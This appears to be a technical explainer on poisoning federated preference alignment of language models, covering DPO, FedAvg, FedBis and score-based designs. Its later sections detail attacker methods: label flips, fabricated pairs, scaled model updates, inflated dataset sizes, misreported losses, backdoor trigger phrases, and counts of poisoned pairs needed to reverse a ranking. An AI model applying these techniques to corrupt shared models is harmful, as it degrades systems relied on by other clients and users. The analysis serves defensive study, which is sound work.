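# Poisoning of federated preference alignment and federated RLHF by malicious clients

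## What is federated preference alignment, and why can it be poisoned?

Federated preference alignment trains a language model on people's judgements of its answers without collecting those judgements in one place. Each participant, or *client*, keeps its own judgements and trains on them locally. A client may be a phone, a firm or a hospital. A central server receives only the results of that training and combines them into a shared model. This approach joins two older methods, preference alignment and federated learning. Preference alignment turns comparisons between answers into a training signal, and federated learning trains one model across many machines that do not share their data.

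Poisoning means deliberately corrupting what a model learns from. Here, a *malicious client* does this by misreporting its judgements, inventing them or sending the server false results. The distributed-computing literature calls such participants "Byzantine". False judgements enter the model by the same route as honest ones, starting with a single comparison.

### What one label does

A *preference pair* consists of a person's prompt to a language model, two answers from the model, and the person's mark showing which answer is better. *OpenFedLLM* (Ye, Wang and colleagues, 2024) describes a software framework for federated training of language models and includes an example of such a pair. The prompt is a question about how to make a bomb, the preferred answer is a refusal, and the rejected answer starts to list the steps.

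Training needs numbers, and the usual way to get them from such marks is the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) introduces it through hidden strengths: every item has a positive strength p, and a judge picks item i over item j with probability p_i / (p_i + p_j). If the strength is written as e^r, where r can be any number, the formula for two answers A and B becomes

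P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)).

Here r is the *reward* of an answer, and σ is the logistic function, σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)), which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Equal rewards give a probability of 0.5, a difference of 1 gives 0.73, and a difference of 3 gives 0.95. Only the difference matters, so adding 10 to both rewards changes nothing. The reward of the preferred answer minus that of the rejected answer is called the *margin*. The formula treats each choice as a noisy reading of the rewards, so it allows for people sometimes picking the worse answer.

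Nobody observes r directly. A *reward model* estimates it: typically a copy of the language model with one extra layer that outputs a single score. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, give the loss that such a model is trained to minimise:

L_R = −E[ log σ( r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l) ) ].

In this formula, x is the prompt, y_w the preferred answer (w for "winner"), y_l the rejected one, and E an average over all the preference pairs in the dataset. The label alone determines which answer's score a training step raises, regardless of how the answers are worded. Suppose the reward model gives the refusal in the bomb example a score of 1 and the instructions a score of 0. If the refusal is labeled as preferred, the loss for this pair is 0.31, and a training step widens the margin a little. If the instructions are labeled as preferred instead, the same texts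 and scores produce a loss of 1.31, and the training step lowers the score of the refusal and raises that of the instructions.

### From rewards to behaviour

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) uses the finished reward model to train the language model itself. In this setting the language model goes by the name of *policy*, and π(y|x) is the probability with which it produces answer y to prompt x. Training looks for the policy that maximises

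E[ r(x, y) ] − β · KL( π(y|x) ‖ π_ref(y|x) ),

where the average now runs over answers that the policy itself writes. The *reference model* π_ref is a frozen copy of the model from before this stage. KL is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, the average of log(π/π_ref) over the policy's own answers, and it measures how far the policy has moved away from the reference. The number β sets the price of moving. Rafailov and colleagues explain why there has to be a price: the reward model is accurate only on text like the text it was trained on, and a policy free to wander can collapse into a few high-scoring answers.

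The best policy under this objective has an exact form:

π(y|x) = (1 / Z(x)) · π_ref(y|x) · exp( r(x, y) / β ).

Z(x) is the constant that makes the probabilities for one prompt add up to 1. So the optimal policy is the reference model with every answer reweighted by the exponential of its reward divided by β. With β at 0.1, a reward advantage of 0.2 multiplies the odds of one answer over another by e², or about 7.4. An error of 0.2 in the reward has the same effect as a true difference of that size.

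Z(x) is a sum over every possible answer, which nobody can compute in practice. Direct preference optimization (DPO), the method that Rafailov and colleagues propose, gets around it by solving the equation above for the reward:

r(x, y) = β log( π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) ) + β log Z(x).

The second term depends on the prompt alone. It is identical for both answers in a pair and cancels out of the margin. Substituting what remains into the reward-model loss gives the DPO loss:

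L_DPO = −E[ log σ( β log( π(y_w|x) / π_ref(y_w|x) ) − β log( π(y_l|x) / π_ref(y_l|x) ) ) ].

There is no longer a separate reward model or any reinforcement learning. The policy defines an *implied reward*, r̂(x, y) = β log( π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) ), which is positive for answers that are more probable under the policy than under the reference model and negative for those that are less probable.

A DPO training step raises the probability of the preferred answer y_w and lowers that of the rejected answer y_l, with a step size proportional to σ( r̂(x, y_l) − r̂(x, y_w) ). This weight is exactly one half for every pair at the start, when the policy and the reference model are identical. It shrinks towards 0 as the policy learns to rank the two answers as the label does, and rises towards 1 if the policy ranks them the other way. Rafailov and colleagues found that the language model can degenerate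 without this weight. However, the weight also makes DPO train hardest on pairs whose labels contradict what the model has already learned, whether the model is wrong, the annotator made a mistake, or someone lied.

### Training without pooling the data

Everything so far assumes one dataset in one place. Federated averaging (FedAvg), which McMahan, Moore and colleagues (2016), in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data*, developed at Google with mobile phones in mind, removes that assumption. Training proceeds in rounds:

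1. The server picks a random share of the clients and sends them the current model.
2. Each of these clients trains the model on its own data, often for several passes.
3. Each client uploads its updated model. The data stay where they are.
4. The server averages the uploaded models, and the average is the starting point of the next round.

The average is a weighted one. If θ_k is the model that client k returns, n_k the number of training examples it holds, and n the total over the clients in the round, then the new model is

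θ_new = Σ (n_k / n) · θ_k.

A client with twice as much data gets twice the weight. The server holds none of the data, so it has to rely on each client to report the size of its dataset, n_k.

Averaging the weights of separately trained neural networks can work well if the networks start from the same weights. McMahan and colleagues tested this with pairs of small networks that learned to read handwritten digits, each from its own 600 examples. When both networks started from the same random weights, their average did clearly better on the full training set than either network alone, but the average was bad when they started from different weights. The broadcast in step 1 gives clients this common starting point in every round.

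Because language models are so large, clients send a low-rank adapter (LoRA) instead of the full model. In the technique described in *LoRA* (Hu, Shen and colleagues, 2021), the original weight matrices stay frozen and training changes only the adapter, a small correction to them that is the product of two thin matrices. For GPT-3, which has 175 billion parameters, this reduced the stored file from 350 GB to 35 MB.

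A designer can adapt the procedure to preferences by changing only the loss in step 2. Ye and colleagues use the DPO loss and call the result FedDPO. In other designs, clients train a model to judge answers, or send the server scores instead of model updates.

### The case for keeping preferences local

The first reason advocates give for federated preference alignment is privacy. Wu, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Federated RLHF with Aggregated Client Preference for LLMs*, point out that a preference pair contains whatever the user asked, and that most users would not share their private questions along with their reactions to the answers. Koo, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Federated Variational Preference Alignment with Gumbel-Softmax Prior for Personalized User Preferences*, add that good preference data often reflect personal, cultural and political views. Jiang, Liu and Sarkar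 (2026), in *Why Distributed LLM Post-Training and Decentralized Alignment Are Now Essential*, extend the concern to professionals, since a clinician's rating of a diagnostic answer may be linked to a patient's record, and a lawyer's rating to privileged advice.

Wu and colleagues cite the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) and California's privacy act as obstacles to training on private data without explicit consent. Jiang and colleagues call the federated arrangement "architecturally compliant", which is a stronger claim than regulators have made. In *TechDispatch #1/2025* (2025), the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) presents federated learning as a way to reduce privacy risks where sensitivity or regulation makes central collection impractical. But the Spanish data protection agency (AEPD), in its *TechDispatch on Federated Learning*, cautions against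 assuming that the exchanged data or the resulting models are anonymous. McMahan and colleagues had already noted that for some simple models an update reveals exactly which words a user typed.

Another argument for federated alignment is that hired annotators, or a chatbot standing in for them, may not want what real users want. Wu and colleagues set out to close this gap. Jiang and colleagues argue that central annotation over-represents English-speaking, Western and high-income people, and that a rural hospital in Kenya or a legal clinic in Bangladesh could take part in alignment if it did not have to surrender its data. They answer the objection that this uses too much bandwidth by saying that an adapter for a 7-billion-parameter model comes to about 670 MB per round. (The full model at the same precision would be about 28 GB.) They call that manageable for organisations with good networks,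 but their reply does not cover phone users on slow connections.

Jiang and colleagues also count robustness among the advantages. They argue that a central dataset is a single target, whereas a malicious client in a distributed system can influence only its own contribution, and that careful aggregation can limit the effect of that contribution. This is the weakest part of their case, because the contribution goes into a model that every client receives, so the harm spreads to other clients. None of the five training set-ups they compare includes a malicious client, and they list robustness against such clients as an unsolved problem.

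### What the server cannot check

A company that pools its preference data can read them. It can have a second person label a sample, look up everything a suspicious annotator submitted, and delete it. The server in a FedAvg system has only model updates, which are long lists of numbers that mix together the effects of hundreds of judgements. The server can't inspect the preference data in designs that exchange scores either. In *A Systematic Evaluation of Preference Aggregation in Federated RLHF* (2025) and in *APPA* (2026), the server sends out sample answers, and each group of users runs them through a local model of its preferences and returns only the rewards. A false score arrives in the same form as a sincere one. McMahan and colleagues recognized the problem from the beginning. They listed clients that "send corrupted updates" among the practical issues for a deployed system, but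 left them outside the scope of their work.

This is true of any kind of federated learning because of how the systems are built. Preferences make it worse because a preference label often has no ground truth. If a client labels a photograph of a cat as a dog, anyone who sees the photograph can correct the label. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the example of a detailed answer that one user prefers and another finds too verbose. A client that says it prefers the shorter answer may be lying, but no fact about the two answers would expose the lie.

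Experts can disagree widely even when the stakes are high. Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026), in *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback*, had three certified psychiatrists rate 360 AI-generated answers to mental-health questions using the same rubric. Their agreement, measured by intraclass correlation (1 would be perfect), ranged from 0.087 to 0.295 depending on which quality of the answers they were rating; the customary minimum is 0.40. They disagreed most about answers on suicide and self-harm. Interviews traced the differences to coherent but incompatible clinical outlooks, with one rater putting safety first and another giving more weight to keeping the patient engaged. A server that treated the outlying rater as an attacker would have discarded a psychiatrist's considered opinion.

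Some labels may not express a settled preference. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) found that removing the least consistent annotators reversed the majority's verdict on harmfulness for 18.6% of prompts. Both studies used centrally gathered ratings on a scale, so they apply to federated preference pairs only by analogy. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that people probably do have stable preferences where one answer is clearly better. The bomb example is surely such a case, and a reader would spot a swapped label there at once. In a federated system, however, only people at the client that swapped the label can read the pair.

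## How do federated systems learn preferences, and what does each client send?

Depending on the design, each client sends the server either part of a language model, a small model that compares answers, or a list of scores. The kind of message determines where a false judgement enters the shared model and how much of its effect the server can observe. All the experiments described here used honest clients, so their results show how well each design learns preferences when there is no attack.

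### Training the language model on each client

FedDPO, which Ye and colleagues released in 2024, trains the shared model most directly on preference judgements. All clients hold the same frozen, instruction-tuned language model. Each client trains its copy of a shared LoRA adapter with the DPO loss, and the server combines the copies using FedAvg. The frozen model also serves as the DPO reference model for every client in every round. Each client uploads 4.2 million parameters, compared with 6.7 billion in the full model.

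Ye and colleagues chose DPO because RLHF requires an extra stage to train a reward model and because reinforcement learning is unstable. Restarting a failed run takes a lot of resources with many clients.

The FedDPO experiments started with an "uncensored" chat model with 7 billion parameters, which had learned to follow instructions but had no training in human values. The data was split at random among five clients, two of which took part in each of the 100 rounds. A client trained for 10 steps on batches of 32 pairs, so each upload combined the effects of 320 comparisons. One dataset, HH-RLHF, has 161,000 pairs about helpfulness and harmlessness. After training on it with FedAvg, the model refused 39.0% of the harmful requests in the AdvBench test set, compared with 15.6% for the starting model and 31.4% for a model trained on one client's data alone. Scores on MT-Bench, a conversation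 test marked out of 10, rose more modestly, from 4.05 to 4.20.

The second dataset, UltraFeedback, has 62,000 prompts with answers from several language models. Local training on one client's data raised the MT-Bench score from 4.05 to 4.35, and FedAvg raised it to 4.52. SCAFFOLD, a variant of FedAvg that corrects for differences between clients, scored only 4.16, which contradicts Ye and colleagues' statement that every federated method beat local training on this dataset. Plain FedAvg beat local training on every measure, but the setting was easy because a random split gives all clients much the same preferences.

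DPO also needs two answers to the same prompt, and chatbot users usually see only one. Kahneman-Tversky optimisation (KTO) needs a single answer marked "good" or "bad", much like a thumbs-up button. Spadea and Seneviratne (2025), in *Federated Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models*, compared the two methods on Alpaca-7B, an instruction-following model, using real chatbot conversations grouped by user. For KTO, they split each pair into one good example and one bad one.

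KTO scored higher than DPO in all 21 comparisons, across seven ways of combining the clients' updates and three benchmarks. With FedAvg, the KTO model refused 15.8% of the AdvBench requests, against 12.5% for DPO, and scored 8.14 against 7.84 on the first turn of MT-Bench. Spadea and Seneviratne then shuffled the single answers among the clients, so that the good and bad answers to a prompt could end up with different clients. DPO cannot use such data, but KTO models trained on it still beat the earlier DPO models in 20 of the 21 comparisons.

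These margins deserve some caution because the paper gives no error ranges and another language model, JudgeLM-13B, graded the conversations. Even the safest model in the comparison refused only 17.5% of the harmful requests. With KTO, clients still send the server an adapter. But contributing takes less effort, both for honest users and for anyone who invents feedback, because a training example needs only one answer and one mark.

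### When clients hold different reference models

DPO measures reward relative to the reference model, so two clients with different references attach different rewards to the same answer. Jiang and colleagues call this *reference drift*. If clients i and j share a policy π but have references π_i and π_j, their implied rewards differ by

β log( π(y|x) / π_i(y|x) ) − β log( π(y|x) / π_j(y|x) ) = β log( π_j(y|x) / π_i(y|x) ).

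The policy cancels out, leaving only the mismatch between the reference models. With β at 0.1, a reference that gives an answer twice the probability shifts its implied reward by about 0.07. Ye and colleagues' FedDPO avoids this problem because every client uses the same fixed reference. References can differ when clients start from different models or update their references at different times.

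Jiang and colleagues illustrate the danger with two clients that prefer opposite answers in the same pair, each with a reference model that already leans towards its preferred answer. Their gradients point in nearly opposite directions, so the average is close to zero and training stalls. They claim that a shared reference would prevent this, but in the DPO gradient for a given pair, the label alone fixes the direction of a training step, and the reference affects only its size. Two clients with opposite labels therefore push the model in opposite directions whatever references they use. If they share a reference and start from it, both steps have a weight of exactly one half and cancel completely. The disagreement causes the stall, although unequal references can tilt the average towards one client.

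Jiang and colleagues' remedy is the *synchronized reference update*, in which the server broadcasts the current averaged policy every few rounds and all clients adopt it as their new reference. They tested it at a very small scale, using a network of about 16 million parameters trained from scratch, 120 preference pairs and five clients. Three clients held mostly HH-RLHF dialogues, and the other two mostly answers from Reddit.

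An untrained policy has a DPO loss of ln 2, or about 0.69, because its margin is zero on every pair. FedDPO without synchronization ended its 50 rounds at 0.68 to 0.70, so it had learned almost nothing. With an update every four rounds, its loss fell to 0.62, and training on the pooled data reached 0.42.

The best distributed run, which reached a loss of 0.55, fits the theory poorly because its clients kept their original references frozen. It had no server, and each client averaged its model with those of two neighbours in a ring. When the clients in the ring periodically reset their references to an average of their neighbours' policies, the loss stayed near 0.69. Jiang and colleagues suggest that the resets were too frequent for the ring. The losses are also hard to compare, because a reset makes the policy and the reference identical again, which alone returns the loss to 0.69 if it is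 measured against the new reference. Jiang and colleagues present the test as a proof of concept, and the results support little more than that.

With a fixed reference, the β penalty keeps the policy near the original model throughout training. When synchronization resets the reference, the penalty instead keeps the policy near the latest averaged model, including anything false that clients have taught it by then. This follows from the formula, but the experiment did not examine it.

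### Training a judge instead

Wu and colleagues put a judge between the clients and the language model. In their design, FedBis, clients train a *binary selector*: a language model that reads a prompt with two answers, A and B, and outputs the letter of the better one. An ordinary reward model scores the two answers separately and has to keep both calculations in memory during training, which is a heavy load for a phone. The selector handles the pair as one classification problem. The procedure has four steps:

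1. A client builds its dataset from everyday use. The chatbot writes two answers to a query, and the user picks one. Each pair enters the dataset in both orders, so that the selector does not learn to favour a position.
2. The clients and the server train one shared selector by FedAvg.
3. The server takes prompts of its own and has the language model write several answers to each. The finished selector then chooses between every two answers. Four answers to a prompt make six pairs.
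4. The server trains the language model with DPO on these machine-made labels.

A client's judgement therefore reaches the language model indirectly, through labels on prompts that the client may never have seen. The server can read every pair and its label before training starts, which FedDPO does not allow.

The server could also run a single client's selector on test pairs and check its choices. But Wu and colleagues suggest protecting clients with secure aggregation, a cryptographic technique that shows the server only the combined result. That would prevent the server from inferring one client's preferences, but also from testing that client's selector.

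For their experiments they divided two public datasets among simulated clients. The first has 92,858 human comparisons of summaries of Reddit posts. Each of the 53 people who had made the comparisons became a client, with anything from 1 to 12,985 of them. Another language model, Auto-J, then judged how often the trained model's summaries beat human-written ones:

| Training | Gemma-2B | LLaMA-2-7B |
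|---|---|---|
| None of the methods below | 67.3% | 76.8% |
| FedDPO | 49.0% | 77.0% |
| FedBis, best selector | 86.7% | 91.9% |
| FedBiscuit, best selector | 83.8% | 91.3% |

FedBiscuit is the version of FedBis with several selectors. FedDPO stayed level with the untrained model on LLaMA-2-7B, although Wu and colleagues state that it and their other baseline fell at least 20% below the untrained models. They attribute FedDPO's poor result on Gemma-2B to the clients' pairs, which contain answers the model would not have written itself, whereas FedBis labels the model's own output. Larger selectors did not always give better results, and the best score for Gemma-2B came from the smallest selector, which had half a billion parameters.

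The gains were much smaller on the other task, question answering. The 200 clients held 260,814 comparisons from Reddit, which used likes as a proxy for preferences, and each client had a different mix of topics. Models were scored by how often their answers beat GPT-4's, adjusted for length. LLaMA-2-7B went from 4.8% to 5.0% with FedDPO, 5.3% with FedBis and 5.6% with FedBiscuit. The stated uncertainty on the last two figures is about 0.3 points, so their order could be due to chance. The figures also come from the best saved checkpoint of each run.

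### Several judges and a vote

FedBiscuit trains an odd number of selectors, three or five in the experiments, each on a different cluster of clients. This addresses two weaknesses of a single selector. Clients with different preferences train it toward conflicting choices, and a language model trained against it can learn to produce responses that it selects but that are no better, a problem called reward hacking.

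Each selector first trains for 50 warm-up rounds with randomly chosen clients. The server then sends all the selectors to every client, and each client reports every selector's average loss on its held-out data. The server assigns each client to the selector with the lowest reported loss. If a selector gets too many clients, the server moves the surplus to other clusters, where their losses are higher, until cluster sizes differ by at most one. It repeats the grouping every 50 or 100 rounds. After training, the selectors label each generated pair by majority vote.

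A FedBiscuit client sends the server a trained selector and a short list of losses. The losses determine which selector the client helps train. The server cannot recompute them because they depend on data it does not have.

The averaging rule changes too. If p_m is client m's share of the total weight over all clients, and φ_m is the selector it returns, then the new selector for a cluster is

φ_new = (1 − Σ p_m) · φ_old + Σ p_m · φ_m,

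where the sums run over the clients in that cluster that took part in the round. Take 200 clients with equal shares, of which ten take part. In FedBis each of the ten supplies a tenth of the new selector. By the FedBiscuit formula each supplies 0.5% of its cluster's selector, and the old selector supplies nearly all the rest. That slows down honest and malicious clients alike.

FedBis multiplies each participant's share by the total number of clients and divides by the number taking part, which gives the right average only over many rounds. If shares follow dataset size, the busiest person in the summary data has 14% of the total. If that person is one of 5 clients taking part out of 53, their selector would have a weight of 1.48, while all the weights in an ordinary average add up to 1. The 1.48 is calculated from the published formula, and the software may handle the case differently.

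FedBis did better than FedBiscuit on the summarization task with most selectors. Wu and colleagues think this is because the annotators had met from time to time to agree on their standards, which left little disagreement for separate clusters to capture.

### Scoring the model's answers

In other designs, clients do not routinely train a model. Each client is a group of people, such as a country, and responds to the server with scores for the model's outputs. The server keeps the language model and updates it with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm that makes high-scoring outputs more likely while limiting how much each update changes the model.

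The scores come from PluralLLM, a small model that predicts how a group would answer a survey question. As *APPA* describes it, the groups first train this predictor together with FedAvg and then freeze it. From then on every group uses the same predictor but supplies a few examples from its private data as context, and these make the predictions specific to the group. A round of training then runs as follows:

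1. The server gives the language model survey questions. The model answers each with a probability for every option, or with a ranking of the options.
2. The server sends the questions and the model's answers to all groups.
3. Each group compares the answer with PluralLLM's prediction for its own members and returns a number for the match.
4. The server combines the groups' numbers into one reward for each answer and takes a PPO step.

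For rankings, one such number is the Borda score as *A Systematic Evaluation of Preference Aggregation in Federated RLHF* defines it. With four options, the model earns 4 points for putting the right option first, and 3, 2 and 1 points for getting the second, third and fourth places right. The total is divided by 10, so a ranking with only the first place right scores 0.4.

The research question in both papers is how to combine the groups' numbers. A plain average can leave a minority badly served, and taking the minimum lets the least satisfied group determine every reward. The adaptive rule in *APPA* gives more weight to groups that have done badly so far. The server keeps a running average h_g of each group's scores and computes

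α_g = exp( (1 − h_g) / 0.1 ) / Σ exp( (1 − h_k) / 0.1 ),

with the sum over all groups k. A group whose past scores are lower by 0.1 gets e, or about 2.7, times the weight. The reward for an answer is then log( (1/N) Σ exp(α_g r_g) ), where N is the number of groups and r_g is group g's score. The server uses this rule only while the groups' scores differ noticeably. It calculates 1 / (1 + c²) for each question, where c is the standard deviation of the scores divided by their mean, and the average over all questions is the fairness index. Identical scores give an index of 1. Above 0.99, which corresponds to a spread of about a tenth of the mean, the server returns to the plain average.

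The 2025 evaluation tested an earlier version on Gemma-2B, with countries as groups and 2,554 questions from international opinion surveys. In the ranking task with Borda rewards, the adaptive rule had the best average score (0.61, against 0.58 for plain averaging) and the best fairness index (0.95 against 0.92). But the lowest score for any country was slightly higher under plain averaging, at 0.47 against 0.45. The paper's text reports a worst-group score of 0.61 for the adaptive rule, but this appears to be the average. When the model predicted probabilities instead, the combining rules often performed almost identically.

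*APPA* followed in 2026 with three small models and a second set of surveys, in which the groups are parts of the American population. It reports gains of up to 28% over plain averaging for the worst-served group. On the international questions, Gemma-2-2B reached an average match of 0.861 out of 1 when it predicted probabilities. The worst-served country scored 0.843, and the fairness index was above 0.999. In the eight countries that the paper plots separately, the match improved by about 0.2 over the untrained model.

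There were exceptions on the American surveys. With the smallest model, Qwen3-0.6B, the minimum rule gave a better average match than the adaptive rule, 0.823 against 0.780. In the ranking task with Llama-3.2-3B, the minimum rule served the worst-off group slightly better.

Both papers treat PluralLLM's predictions as the truth about what a group wants, in training and in the final evaluation. If corrupted updates had distorted the predictor before it was frozen, the language model would learn the distorted preferences and still score well on them. This follows from the set-up, but neither paper tests it. A group can influence the outcome through model updates while the predictor is being trained, and through scores afterwards.

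### Local reinforcement learning and personal models

FedRLHF, which Fan, Tan and colleagues proposed in December 2024, runs reinforcement learning on the clients. Each client shapes its own reward from local feedback, trains a policy against that reward and sends the resulting model weights to the server, as in FedDPO. The server then averages the policies. It receives neither the feedback nor the reward, so a malicious client could falsify either one. *APPA* criticizes this approach because every client has to do substantial training in each round.

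Two proposals from 2026 adapt to individual preferences instead of aiming for one model for everyone. FedPDPO, by Zhu, Yi and colleagues, adapts DPO to each client's preferences. Koo and colleagues use a variational method, which treats a user's taste as a hidden variable and infers it from the user's choices. According to Jiang and colleagues, personalised federated learning typically splits a model's parameters into a shared part and a part specific to each client. In such a system, corruption reaches other clients through the shared part but not through a client's own part.

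### What reaches the server

A server that receives individual models can run them on its own prompts. With secure aggregation, it could run only the combined model. The table assumes no secure aggregation.

| Design | What a client sends | What the server can inspect |
|---|---|---|
| FedDPO and federated KTO | An adapter for the language model, and the stated size of its dataset | The adapter's numbers, and how the model behaves with it |
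| FedBis | A trained selector | The selector's choices on test pairs, and every generated pair with its label |
| FedBiscuit | A trained selector, and its loss for each of the shared selectors | The same as in FedBis, plus each selector's vote; the losses only as reported |
| PluralLLM with PPO, including APPA | Updates to the predictor at first, then scores for the model's answers | The predictor, the questions and answers, and each group's scores, but not the private examples behind them |
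| FedRLHF | An update from a locally trained policy | The policy's numbers and behaviour, but not the feedback or the local reward |

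## What can a malicious client change, and how far does it move the reward or the policy?

A malicious client controls everything on its own machine. It can relabel its preference pairs, invent new ones, alter its trained model, or misreport the numbers it sends with that model. How far this moves the shared model depends less on how many clients are malicious than on how much honest data covers the same question. The Bradley-Terry and DPO formulas are enough to estimate the effect, but no published experiment appears to have measured it with malicious clients that flip preference pairs in federated DPO or federated reward learning.

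### What a client can falsify

The simplest falsification is a label flip, which swaps the preferred and rejected answers in an existing pair. Wu, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Preference Poisoning Attacks on Reward Model Learning*, describe how this could happen when a company gathers comparisons centrally. An attacker can sign up as an annotator on a platform such as Amazon Mechanical Turk, bribe existing annotators, open fake accounts, or infect users' devices with malware that submits choices for them. Each route takes money or effort, which limits how many labels the attacker can flip. The attacker also cannot change the prompts or answers, because the survey's operator fixes them beforehand. Kusaka, Saito and colleagues (2025), in *Cost-Minimized Label-Flipping Poisoning Attack to LLM Alignment*, make the same assumption and argue that a dishonest annotator who controls only the labels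 is the most realistic threat.

In a federated system, the server never sees the preference pairs, so a malicious client can fabricate as many as it likes, with any prompts and answers.

It can also ignore the data and edit the model it returns. Suppose a client has weight w in the average, the shared model is currently θ_old, and the attacker wants it to become θ*. The client sends

θ_old + (θ* − θ_old) / w.

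If the other clients' models have barely moved from θ_old, the average lands close to θ*. A client with a tenth of the weight has to multiply the desired change by ten. Flipped pairs cannot produce that multiplication in a single training step, because the DPO loss gives each pair a weight between 0 and 1. Ruining a model takes even less skill. In a *FedReason* (2026) experiment, three of ten clients reversed the sign of their updates, and the FedAvg model stayed at chance accuracy. That model was learning to classify, not to rank answers, but FedAvg averages updates the same way for both tasks.

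A client can raise its weight without changing its model by overstating the size of its dataset. If one of ten clients with 100 pairs each claims to have 1,000, its weight rises from 10% to 53%.

FedBiscuit clients can also misreport their losses for each selector, which the server uses to sort them into clusters. A client can choose its cluster by reporting a low loss for one selector and very high losses for the rest. The server later balances the cluster sizes, but this would not dislodge the client. According to *Rethinking Personalized Reward Modeling for LLMs under Preference Heterogeneity* (2026), the server chooses the moves that increase the losses least, so it would move honest clients before one that reports very high losses everywhere else. Several malicious clients could gather in one cluster this way, although nobody seems to have tried it.

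Where clients return scores, a malicious client can send a false number without training anything. *Federated Agent Optimization* (2026) outlines an especially lightweight design of this type: a language model at the server proposes a reward function or a written rubric, and each client scores the proposal against its private records. The limited range of a score offers some protection. If scores run from 0 to 1 and the server takes a plain average over N clients, one client can shift the result by at most 1/N. Model updates have no such limit unless the server imposes one.

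### Goals, numbers and honest mistakes

An untargeted attacker tries to make the model worse in general. *From Data Heterogeneity to Convergence* (2026), a review of federated learning, distinguishes untargeted attacks from targeted ones and from backdoors, which leave the model working normally until a particular input triggers them. In preference learning, an attacker could plant a backdoor by fabricating pairs whose prompts contain a secret phrase and whose "preferred" answers are harmful.

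Attacks on a topic fall between these extremes. Wu, Wang and colleagues define a promotion attack as one that raises the probability that the reward model scores a target answer at least as high as a randomly drawn alternative, and a demotion attack as one that lowers it. In one of their examples, an attacker wants a chatbot to stop mentioning vaccines when people ask about an infectious disease. *Poison Once, Refuse Forever* (2025) describes an attack with a similar goal in federated instruction tuning, which trains on example answers instead of preferences. Malicious clients train on refusals about one subject so that the shared model will decline to discuss it.

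The attacker's goal affects how easily the operator notices the attack. Wu, Wang and colleagues judge an attack's stealth by how much the reward model's overall test accuracy drops. An untargeted attacker aims to cause that drop, so success reveals the attack. An attack on a rare topic, however, can succeed completely and hardly change overall accuracy.

Assumptions about what the attacker knows vary. *Rethinking Byzantine Robustness in Federated Recommendation from Sparse Aggregation Perspective* (2025) makes the common worst-case assumption that malicious clients know every honest client's gradient, coordinate with one another and can send anything. A client in federated preference learning would usually know less. It receives the shared model, so it knows the architecture and current weights, but it cannot read other clients' preference pairs.

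One person may control many clients, which helps an attack even if it adds no data. An attacker with 100 false pairs can give 50 to each of two clients or 5 to each of twenty, and a client with 5 looks much more ordinary. With more clients, the server is also more likely to pick at least one of them in any given round.

Honest people also mislabel preference pairs, usually 5% to 20% of them according to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026). *Provably Robust DPO* (Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan, 2024) treats these errors as random, with every label equally likely to be wrong. An attacker can choose which labels to corrupt, so the same number of wrong labels can do very different amounts of damage. *Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks* (Yang, Xu and Lai, 2026) points out that most work on robust preference training deals with random noise rather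 than deliberate corruption.

### Flips spread evenly over the data

Suppose a share p of honest judgements favour answer A over answer B, and someone flips a random share ε of the labels. A vote for A in the corrupted data is either an honest vote for A that nobody touched or an honest vote for B that the attacker flipped. Adding the two gives the new share:

p' = (1 − ε)p + ε(1 − p) = (1 − 2ε)p + ε.

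A Bradley-Terry reward model fitted to enough of these labels learns a margin equal to the log-odds, ln(p' / (1 − p')). With p = 0.8 and ε = 0.2, p' is 0.68 and the margin falls by almost half, from 1.39 to 0.75, though the model still ranks A first.

Subtracting one half from both sides shows why the ranking survives:

p' − ½ = (1 − 2ε)(p − ½).

Randomly flipping labels shrinks the preferred response's lead over the other by the same factor in every comparison, and reverses it only if more than half of the labels are flipped. More data does not correct this, because the fitted margin converges to the wrong value. Chowdhury and colleagues call this a bias in the preferences.

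The honest share p may already reflect labeling mistakes. If 10% of honest labels are wrong, a true share of 87.5% appears as 80%. If malicious clients then flip 20% of the labels, the combined flip rate is 26% rather than 30%, because some of their flips correct honest mistakes.

An attacker who wants B to win would do better than flip at random, since flipping an honest vote for B hands a vote to A. If malicious clients hold a share ε of the pairs and label all of them for B, then

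p' = (1 − ε)p.

The same numbers now give p' = 0.64 and a margin of 0.58. B overtakes A once ε exceeds 1 − 1/(2p). This threshold falls as honest judgements become more evenly split, from 37.5% when 80% of them favour A to 17% when 60% do.

### A rare topic

In these formulas, ε is a share of *comparable pairs*, the pairs from which the model learns one particular comparison. It can differ greatly from the share of malicious clients.

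Take ten clients with 1,000 pairs each. Eight are honest, and each holds 3 pairs on some rare topic. The other two are malicious, and each holds 50 flipped pairs on it. That makes 24 honest pairs against 100 flipped ones, so ε is 0.81. If 80% of honest judgements favour A, then

p' = (1 − 1.61) × 0.8 + 0.81 ≈ 0.32.

The margin is now −0.77, and the reward model ranks B above A. The attackers make up a fifth of the clients, and their flipped pairs are 1% of all the data. They also report their dataset sizes truthfully. Each has 1,000 pairs and gets a tenth of the weight, like every other client.

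They also used many more pairs than they needed. With 24 honest pairs on the topic, 25 flipped pairs reverse the ranking, and so do 15 fabricated pairs that all favour B. In general, fabricated pairs of this type have to outnumber (2p − 1)m, where m is the number of honest pairs, so the number needed rises in proportion to the honest data on the topic. *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF* (Yang, Xu and Lai, 2026) cites a similar result by Nika and colleagues for a whole dataset, in which the number of pairs needed by an attacker who can only add pairs grows linearly with the amount of existing data.

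For a secret trigger phrase, m is zero because no honest client has a preference pair containing the phrase. The attacker therefore supplies every label on pairs that contain it, and only what the model generalizes from ordinary prompts can counteract those labels.

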